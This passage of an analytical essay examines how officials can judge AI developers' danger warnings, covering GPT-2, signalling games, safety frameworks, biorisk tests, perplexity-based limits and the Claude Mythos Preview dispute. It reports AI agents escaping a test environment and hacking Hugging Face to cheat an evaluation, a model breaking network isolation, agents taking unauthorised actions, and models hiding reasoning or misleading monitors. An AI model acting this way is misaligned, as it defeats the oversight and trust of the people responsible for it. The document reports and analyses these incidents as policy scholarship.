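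Newport's rule has a similar problem. It works well for a newspaper reader, who loses nothing by waiting a month to form a view, but an official may have to decide during that month. If a developer withholds a model because it is dangerous, most independent researchers can't get access to check the warning, so applying the rule strictly would mean disbelieving the warning because the developer acted on it. Discounting a warning entirely also assumes that the developer would be just as likely to give it about a harmless model, and the case sceptics most often cite for this assumption is seven years old.

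### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs on a given theme. In its announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, the company declined to release the full model because of concerns about malicious uses such as misleading news stories, impersonation, spam and phishing. It published a version less than a tenth of the size, and said that withholding the full model was an experiment and that it wasn't sure the decision was right. The announcement doesn't contain the words "too dangerous to release", although The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* and many other accounts attribute them to OpenAI.

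The company then released the model in stages.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version available to the public |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

Between stages, OpenAI shared larger versions with outside researchers and watched for misuse of the smaller ones. In August two graduate students from Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But when OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence that anybody had misused GPT-2, and no wave of machine-written disinformation followed.

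The warning was mostly right that people could use GPT-2 for propaganda. But it was wrong, or at least premature, in predicting that they would, since few seem to have done so.

Sceptics remember the episode as the original false alarm. Marcus notes in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, co-wrote the 2019 announcement, and he says they have used the same tactic ever since: "Scare, hype, release." Defenders see it as the first serious attempt at staged release, which developers now routinely use for models with much more obvious dangers. They can also argue that if it was a mistake, it did little harm, mainly making some researchers wait nine months for the full model.

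How much the GPT-2 false alarm should count against a warning in 2026 depends on how often developers warn when nothing is wrong, which is Marcus's complaint. Working out that rate requires also counting the harmless models they released without a warning. OpenAI published GPT-2's predecessor in 2018 without one, and developers have since released a great many models without holding them back. A few false alarms among all those releases might be a low rate. The sceptics have shown that a developer can be wrong about a danger and that being wrong brought OpenAI a lot of attention, but not that developers warn indiscriminately.

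### When an interested party's word is evidence

A simple game shows how a motive to exaggerate affects the value of a warning. A developer has finished a model and knows whether it is dangerous or harmless, but an official doesn't. The developer can issue a warning, which brings publicity worth 70 units whether or not the warning is true.

If the developer loses nothing by warning, it warns in both cases, because 70 is better than zero, so the official learns nothing from the warning. This is cheap talk at its least informative, and Newport and Sacks think it is what is happening.

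Now suppose that everyone ignores a warning unless the developer also withholds the model from sale, which means giving up 100 units of profit. A developer with a harmless model would gain 70 and lose 100, so it sells the model and keeps quiet. A developer with a dangerous model would also gain 70 and lose 100, but it would avoid 60 units of expected losses from lawsuits, angry customers and its own conscience, so withholding the model leaves it 30 better off. Only the developer with the dangerous model issues the warning, so the official can believe the warning.

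In general, let *b* be the value of the publicity, *S* the lost profit, and *L* the extra loss from selling a model that is dangerous. Withholding separates the dangerous from the harmless when:

**S − L < b < S**

| Value of publicity (*b*) | Gain from withholding a dangerous model | Gain from withholding a harmless model | What the official learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −20 | −80 | Nothing: the developer sells both |
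| 70 | +30 | −30 | The truth: the developer withholds only the dangerous one |
| 120 | +80 | +20 | Nothing: the developer withholds both |

A warning that costs a developer money is evidence of sincerity only if the sacrifice would be harder to bear for a developer whose claim is false. People often overlook this when they argue that a company must be sincere because its warning cost it money. If *L* is zero in the formula, no value of *b* satisfies the condition, and the official can't tell the two developers apart however much money they give up. Making developers pay for the damage their models do raises *L*, which also makes their warnings more believable.

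The game treats publicity as fixed, but an audience that had heard many false warnings would presumably stop listening. It also assumes that the developer knows whether the model is dangerous. Real developers are often unsure, so even a perfect costly signal reveals only what the claimant believes. OpenAI, for example, could have sincerely believed its warnings about GPT-2.

Inspection can also make a claim credible. Unlike a sacrifice, which shows only that the claimant means what they say, an inspection can show that the claim is true. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage points to arms control, where rival states agreed to let each other's inspectors into weapons facilities, and argues that AI developers need some equivalent.

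### Withheld models, pauses and partners

Anthropic's decision about Mythos Preview looks like the costly signal in the game, because the company sells access to models and declined to sell its best one. But it didn't give up all of the revenue, since it gave selected organisations access, and developers can charge business customers for restricted access. If such sales recovered 40 of the 100 units of lost profit, a developer with a harmless model would gain 70 by withholding it and lose only 60, so it would withhold the model too and the signal would fail. A short delay also weakens the signal, because less profit is lost. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already preparing a similar model for a similarly limited release. This suggests that restricted access had some commercial appeal or that both companies saw the same danger, and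 it is hard for outsiders to tell which.

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model, saying it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, it announced that Astra had reached that level for cybersecurity, and that it would release the model broadly while limiting the most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers. The delay was short, but OpenAI still gave something up, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and had good reason not to slow down.

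A sacrifice made with less publicity may be better evidence. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model broke through its network isolation. It disclosed the pause only on 18 November, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). A company that paused for publicity would probably have disclosed it sooner. Anthropic also paused some training and some cybersecurity tests after its agents took unauthorised actions, according to Axios's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

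The organisations that joined Anthropic's defensive programme, Project Glasswing, are another possible signal. The Blaze lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia among them. Nvidia develops AI models of its own, and by taking part it lent some credibility to a competitor's announcement. But joining was cheap, and a member got early use of a tool that finds flaws in its software. A sensible company would accept that offer if the model were merely useful. Membership is therefore decent evidence that Mythos could find flaws and weak evidence that selling it to everyone would have been dangerous. (Whether the warning was accurate depends on what the model actually found.)

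### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the companies were "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. The post had more than 100 million views within days.

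Coxon had a good answer to the charge of self-interest. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026). Anthropic was then preparing to list on the stock market at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan. If Coxon had privately thought the danger was invented, he would have had a strong reason to stay until November. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI too.

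That makes his sincerity hard to doubt, but it is little evidence that he was right, and he disclosed almost nothing that an outsider could check. He told Axios he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, and he released no documents, as Tom's Hardware noted. He also didn't think the models of the time could cause extinction. In a CNN interview quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he said the worst they could do was hack into things and damage infrastructure. His warning was a forecast about what competition would push the companies to do next. The most checkable part was his statement to the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

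The replies from inside Anthropic were more informative than the resignation. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, agreed with Coxon and estimated a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade. That figure has all the weaknesses that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Hubinger is in a position to know that, and admitting it is awkward shortly before a stock-market listing. Samuel Marks, another research leader at the company, wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

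Critics concentrated on how the message spread. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter, reports that the *Wall Street Journal* published its story about 18 minutes before Coxon posted, and that AI-safety advocates shared the post within minutes. It also traces grants to some of the advocates' organisations from a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Wilcox adds that a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon. People with true warnings also want publicity, so none of this is evidence about whether AI is dangerous. But if the advocates already agreed with each other and had arranged to speak together, their agreement adds little to what Coxon said alone.

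The size of a warning's audience is not evidence that the warning is true. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post with one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint and whose post drew 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg thinks the public had become angrier about AI in the meantime, largely because of data centres. True and false beliefs can spread equally easily through the "availability cascades" he also describes, in which a belief comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep repeating it.

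### Amodei's call to slow down

Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay urging developers to increase models' capabilities more slowly. Amodei's first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and might advance faster than people's ability to control it. His second was an incident OpenAI had admitted in July, in which its agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

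Outsiders could check more of this than of Coxon's warning. The Hugging Face attack happened, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had published an investigation of it. The botnet forecast has a deadline of September 2027, so it will become part of the track record that Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing, although the absence of such a botnet would prove little if the companies did slow down. Amodei also promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and in November he wrote that they had begun work (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei, 2026). He also stated that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, but this is hard to assess without knowing what the company would otherwise have earned.

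Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both agreed with Amodei. Sacks replied, "go ahead". He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier, so they could slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frightened them. If they refused to do so until they got the regulation they wanted, he said, people would know they were seeking regulatory capture. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes the reply at length.

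Sacks was in effect asking for a costly signal, which is reasonable, but a refusal is hard to interpret. A developer that is exaggerating won't slow down alone because it would lose money, but one that is afraid may not either, if it expects a less careful competitor to take the lead and build the dangerous system anyway. Carrying on is therefore only weak evidence of insincerity. Refusing a measure is stronger evidence when the measure would help even if nobody else adopted it, such as better containment for the company's own tests.

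Sacks also told the companies to stop pretending that their motives were purely altruistic. He said they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that customers wanted predictable products. He meant this to deflate the companies, but the liability he describes, which is the *L* in the game, is large only if the models can do serious damage. So if a company slows down because it fears liability, that is evidence of danger.

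### The Axios report of 24 November

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their newest models. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal discussions. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, these sources described tests in which models had become difficult and sometimes impossible to control, and in which some models hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees wanted to stop training new models, and some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

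Public evidence supports parts of the report. An Anthropic mathematician had just used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, so unreleased models were clearly more capable than released ones. OpenAI had confirmed the Hugging Face attack and its own twelve-day pause. But the most alarming claim, that the companies sometimes couldn't control their models in tests, rests on anonymous descriptions of experiments that nobody outside the companies can inspect.

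Many of the two dozen sources may have been describing the same few experiments, in which case they are closer to two or three independent witnesses. The fact that they came from two competing companies adds more credibility than their number does. They risked their jobs by speaking, and because they were anonymous they couldn't become famous for it, but they also wouldn't be publicly discredited if their claims proved exaggerated. Greg Casar, a member of Congress from Texas, wanted the public to hear from the employees directly. Sworn testimony would be stronger evidence than their anonymous accounts, because lying to Congress is a crime.

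The companies disputed very little. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that new safety requirements could slow OpenAI's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson objected to the idea that keeping a model internal could make it safe, and said Anthropic might hold back "even when it costs us". Anthropic had delayed the initial training of a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

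Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) questioned the timing of the warnings, which came days after Anthropic had raised a record $94 billion in its stock-market listing and while both companies were lobbying competitors to accept common limits. Warnings meant to impress investors, though, would have been better timed in the weeks before the sale. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reported that Anthropic's prospectus listed "existential risks to humanity" among its risk factors, but this is weak evidence either way. Companies that sell shares can be sued for leaving out a risk and seldom suffer for including one, so their lawyers list almost everything.

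### A lawsuit built on the warnings

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

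The lawsuit can't make Amodei's and Altman's earlier warnings about extinction more credible. Courts sometimes treat statements that damage the speaker as especially reliable, but the risk of damage deters false statements only if the speaker expects it. When Amodei and Altman gave those warnings, neither had much reason to think that nonprofits would use their words to try to shut down their companies.

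The suit could affect new warnings. Executives who repeat the warning now know that it may appear in a complaint, which gives them a reason to stop whether they are sincere or only want publicity. If the suit makes it riskier to issue warnings without making it riskier to sell a dangerous model, both kinds of developer face the same added risk, and some true warnings will disappear along with the false ones.

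Brundage suggests an international scheme to pay whistleblowers who reveal that an assurance of safety was false, modelled on the bounties that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays for reports of financial fraud. The scheme would mainly threaten developers who were hiding a danger, because any employee who knew about it could be paid to report it.

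## The case for fixing the response in advance

An official who first thinks about a danger when the warning arrives has to weigh the evidence, the claimant's motives and the consequences of each mistake all at once. People in the third camp would do most of that work beforehand. They expect the two sides to keep disagreeing about how dangerous AI is, but think they could agree now on which findings would trigger which actions, and that governments could legally require developers to produce those findings.

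### If-then commitments

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes a promise by an AI developer to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if those safeguards aren't ready. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea in 2023. He is married to Anthropic's president and, through that marriage, has a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

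Karnofsky's main example of an if-then commitment is about chemical and biological weapons. The "if" is a *tripwire capability*, in this case the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky has in mind someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep expertise. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop such a person from getting the advice, and must guard the weights so well that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't do both shouldn't release the model or even keep a copy of it.

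Someone who expects this capability next year can accept the promise because they think it will soon bring in serious safeguards. Someone who expects the capability never to arrive can also accept it, because they think it will require little more than some testing.

That works only if a test result can change both their minds. Suppose a sceptic gives a new model a 1% chance of being dangerous and a worried colleague gives it 20%, but both use the 9% action threshold from the earlier example. They agree to use a test that flags 70% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones.

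| | Before the test | If the test flags the model | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic's probability of danger | 1% | 12% | 0.3% |
| Colleague's probability of danger | 20% | 78% | 7% |

They still disagree about the probability, but both would act if the test flags the model and hold off if it doesn't. If the test also flagged 30% of harmless models, a flag would raise the sceptic's probability only to about 2%, and a clean result would leave the colleague's at nearly 10%. Whatever the result, the sceptic would hold off and the colleague would act, so they would have no reason to sign the same commitment. The quality of the tests therefore limits how much agreement this approach can produce.

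Karnofsky also concedes that if-then commitments suit discrete catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents, and that people can't write a tripwire for a danger they haven't thought of. He doesn't expect voluntary promises to restrain companies for long when there is a lot of money to be made, and he suggests that early commitments include an escape clause for when a less careful competitor is about to pull ahead.

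### How a safety framework works

Developers set out such commitments in their safety frameworks. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Typically, the company works out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, defines the capability that would allow this, chooses tests for it and lists the safeguards it will need. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models, but only nine set capability thresholds, and only eight state conditions for halting development.

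Ideally, researchers would test a model by giving novices access to it and some basic equipment, asking them to make a weapon, and comparing them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use substitutes such as laboratory work with a harmless germ, written plans, or sets of questions. Most rely on the easier substitutes because a model that fails an easy test will probably fail at the real task too, but passing one is much weaker evidence that a model could do the real task. Karnofsky therefore recommends leaving a buffer by starting safeguards when the tests suggest that a capability is near.

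Companies also measure from different starting points. For its biological weapons threshold, OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic used the tools of 2023 when it tested Claude Opus 4. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Its framework required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't found that Opus 4 could do this. But as *Activating ASL3 protections* explains, the requirement also applies when the company hasn't yet determined that a model is far enough below that threshold.

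Anthropic concentrated on biological weapons. In its most direct test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring one. One group had only the internet, while another also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group averaged 63%, 2.53 times as much, though every participant made critical errors.

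| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Up to 2.8 times the internet group's score is acceptable; 5 times is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out the danger; above 80% points to it | 83% and 72% |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on more than 80% | Better on 17 of 33 (52%) |

These results support different conclusions, and the trial was too small to settle much. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 percentage points on each group's score, so at the extremes the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, a range that includes both thresholds. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) add that Anthropic didn't explain where the thresholds came from. Five times a score of 25% is 125%,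 so no model could have reached the upper threshold if scores stop at 100%.

Anthropic also didn't know how much hands-on laboratory skill matters, or how much a better plan on paper would help a real attacker. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

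Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's safeguards. The company added classifiers, separate AI models that read prompts and answers as they appear and block a narrow range of dangerous biological information. It paid outsiders to report jailbreaks that worked across many questions, and let vetted customers apply for exemptions. To protect the model's weights, it required two people to authorise access and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them, so that a thief would need a long time to copy such a large file.

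Ho and Berg found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified, because the danger remained plausible after the tests.

### ChatGPT agent

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code on a user's behalf. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) rated it "High" for biological and chemical risk, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this.

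OpenAI relied more on expert opinion than Anthropic had, and its biological tests didn't include a trial comparing people with and without the model. The agent was better than OpenAI's earlier models at correcting faulty laboratory protocols, but worse than the median PhD scientist. On virology troubleshooting it did no better than its predecessors. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave it ten very hard questions that mostly required searching the scientific literature. It answered four, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's o3 model. Seven experts then each spent three to five hours with a version that didn't refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience, but that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

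OpenAI was cautious mainly because small improvements add up. Its previous models had already been close to the High threshold, and the agent was slightly better. A company that compares each model only with the one before could cross a threshold without releasing a model that looked alarming, so this was a good reason to act without a decisive test result.

The agent's safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025). A critical post, *ChatGPT Agent*, complained that OpenAI hadn't said whether it had also put in place the security controls its framework requires for High models. The post added that the standard was too vague for outsiders to have disproved such a claim.

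### A trigger that is hard to switch off

Both companies acted on a suspicion they couldn't confirm, and the action threshold shows why that can be reasonable. Suppose unnecessary filters do 1 unit of harm, mostly by inconveniencing legitimate biologists, and necessary ones prevent 100. The threshold is then about 1%, so a developer that can't bring its estimate of the probability of danger below 1% should turn the filters on. A 1% probability wouldn't justify withdrawing a model from sale, which does far more harm if it turns out to be unnecessary, and neither company did that.

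Karnofsky doubts that anyone will ever fully rule out a tripwire capability. Tests also become less useful as models improve, and Ho and Berg found that models had already overtaken human experts on most public biology question sets. Once a model passes an easy test, that test can't show that the model or its successors lack the capability, so the safeguards stay in place until someone devises a harder test.

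This seems to be what happened. Anthropic called its ASL-3 decision provisional and said it might remove the protections after more testing. But in 2026 it was still applying them to Claude Opus 5, which it treated as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones. OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same precautionary rating as ChatGPT agent, in almost the same words. In August 2026, OpenAI briefly delayed Astra because of a similar trigger one level higher.

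A permanent filter is tolerable. But if "we could not rule it out" triggered a ban on release, the result would be much like the moratorium that a strict burden of proof leads to.

### Using the law to produce evidence

Developers hold much of the evidence needed to improve tests. Casper and colleagues criticised an earlier article by Bommasani on evidence-based policy. Bommasani has since proposed, with other researchers including the sceptic Narayanan, that governments make this evidence easier to get. They want incentives for testing models before release, with developers and outside testers disclosing who paid for the tests and how much access the testers had. They would make large companies publish more about their safety practices, and would monitor the harm that models do in use. They also want a legal "safe harbour" for outside researchers, because testing a model's safeguards often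 means jailbreaking it, which breaks most companies' terms of service and could get a researcher banned or sued. They favour if-then rules, which governments already use in fiscal policy and disaster planning.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* covers many of the same topics. Newsom commissioned it from three academic and policy leaders in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. It recommends "trust but verify", in which companies disclose what they know and outsiders check it. It doesn't endorse any particular bill, but California adopted several of its ideas in SB 53, a year after the veto.

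| Proposal | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Requires large developers to publish one and comply with it |
| Report serious incidents | Requires it |
| Protect whistleblowers | Protects employees who report catastrophic risks |
| Outside evaluation | Requires developers to describe how they use it, but not to use it |
| Safe harbour for outside researchers | Nothing |

SB 53 did more for trust than for verification. According to METR, a developer's framework must describe the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but the law lets the developer choose them. The developer can also change its framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company can therefore comply easily by promising little, while promising a lot exposes it to a legal risk that competitors that promise less avoid.

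The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a little more demanding. Companies that sign it must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model hasn't reached. A company therefore always has a further level defined, though the company still decides where to set each one.

### Companies that set their own thresholds

If a developer writes a threshold, runs the test and can revise the threshold afterwards, others still have to trust the developer. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* accused the company of weakening earlier promises around the time it introduced ASL-3. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has changed. In May 2025, the next threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. For Opus 5, Anthropic instead reported that the model wasn't close to substituting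 for its research scientists and engineers, and that it hadn't dramatically accelerated progress. Those thresholds sound harder to cross.

The company may have rewritten the threshold for innocent reasons, since the early frameworks were experiments and Karnofsky expected parts of them to look ill-conceived within a year or two. But a company whose models were about to cross an inconvenient threshold might make the same change. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to know which test results the company had seen when it rewrote the threshold.

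*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that the whole field has moved its thresholds. It suggests that tripwires written in 2020 would have called for a pause once models behaved deceptively or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have since done both, or come close, and development has continued. The author chose these tripwires knowing that models had crossed them, which weakens the example. A tripwire published in advance, with a date, would avoid this objection.

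Verifying the response can be as hard as verifying the capability. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date, and that Anthropic alone would decide when the work was finished. The author still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had mentioned one in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

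### A shared limit based on perplexity

One remedy is to use a single measure for every developer. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Models learn to do this from a vast amount of text during *pretraining*, usually the first stage of training. The *loss* is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code, which is a perplexity of about 2.7, so it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely options. A recent model with a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of about 2.1, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

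Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a broader proposal under which developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of limits, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

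A limit on loss would apply even to a model with dangerous abilities that nobody had foreseen. Ordinary tripwires lack this advantage because a developer can test only for dangers that somebody has thought of.

Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a basis for a limit. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards it for succeeding at tasks. Kaplan compared several models' losses with their scores on an index of general capability, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

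| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. During that period, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a close relative of o3. A limit on loss alone would probably have missed the progress that led OpenAI to take its own biological precautions.

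Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure. For instance, a developer could leave a subject out of pretraining and teach it later, which would keep the loss high without making the finished model less capable. Or developers might do more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase rewards in ways nobody intended.

Kaplan works for a competitor, but his motives matter little here because the strongest figures against the proposal come from OpenAI. Kaplan and Pachocki are closer than the exchange suggests. Pachocki had conceded that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies, and had proposed combining it with other measurements. Kaplan would combine capability scores with direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up AI research. He would also bring in outside auditors to work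 inside the companies, and delay using each new model to build the next.

IT之家 also reported that, according to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations, and many with far fewer. SB 53, as enacted, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If Kaplan's figure counts operations the way the law does, many of Anthropic's 2026 models fall outside that definition. *The California Report* had warned that policymakers might need to change what a threshold measures as well as its value.

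Any replacement would still need someone to take the measurement. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki's proposal didn't specify the milestone for crossing a limit, how to measure it, or who would verify it. Developers calculate loss on private text with their own unreleased models, so for now an official would have to trust the figures they report.

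## A test case: the dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's decision on 7 April 2026 to withhold Claude Mythos Preview was a judgement based on the evidence, not the result of a threshold fixed in advance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report on the model's test results, explains in a footnote that the company's safety framework did not require it to withhold the model, and concludes elsewhere that catastrophic risks remained low. Outsiders had no agreed threshold to hold the company to, so they argued about whether its claims were true.

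### What Anthropic claimed and what it kept back

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious *zero-days*, flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It said the model had found nearly all of them without human steering and had also written many *exploits*, working attacks that use a flaw. Anthropic concluded that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at both tasks. It expected these abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who wouldn't use them safely, and said the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

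Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay. It also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's technical evidence the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They could describe very little of it because software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, and details of the rest would have helped attackers. For some of the flaws they couldn't describe, they published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can feasibly write a different document that produces the same code, so when Anthropic releases the original, readers can confirm that it existed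 in April and wasn't invented later. Until then, readers can't tell from the hash whether the flaw is real or serious, and Anthropic published hashes for only a small sample of the thousands of flaws.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said Anthropic had left out many details needed to verify its claims. In press remarks collected by the institute, she also objected that the company gave no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rate (how often the model reports a flaw that isn't there). She added that Anthropic's restrictions on the model had prevented independent experts from evaluating it. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a friend in cybersecurity who wanted to know how the model had found the flaws and how much people had helped.

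Anthropic had answered some of this. Carlini and colleagues describe the method in detail. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container, told the model in a short paragraph to find a security vulnerability, and let it read the code, run the program and test possible flaws. They ran many copies of the model, each on a different file, then asked another copy whether each reported flaw was real and interesting.

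They also gave some information about errors. Many of the flaws involved misuse of memory, which a standard tool can detect, so false reports of that kind are easy to weed out. The tool can't confirm flaws in a program's logic, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in. Professional contractors reviewed 198 reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. But Anthropic sent the contractors the most severe reports first, so those 198 may not represent the rest.

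Khlaaf's point about existing tools was harder to answer. Anthropic said that automated tests had run one flawed line of FFmpeg, a widely used video library, five million times without catching the problem. But a company choosing examples afterwards will naturally pick flaws that older tools missed, so this example doesn't show how many flaws those tools find that Mythos would miss.

### What officials did in the first week

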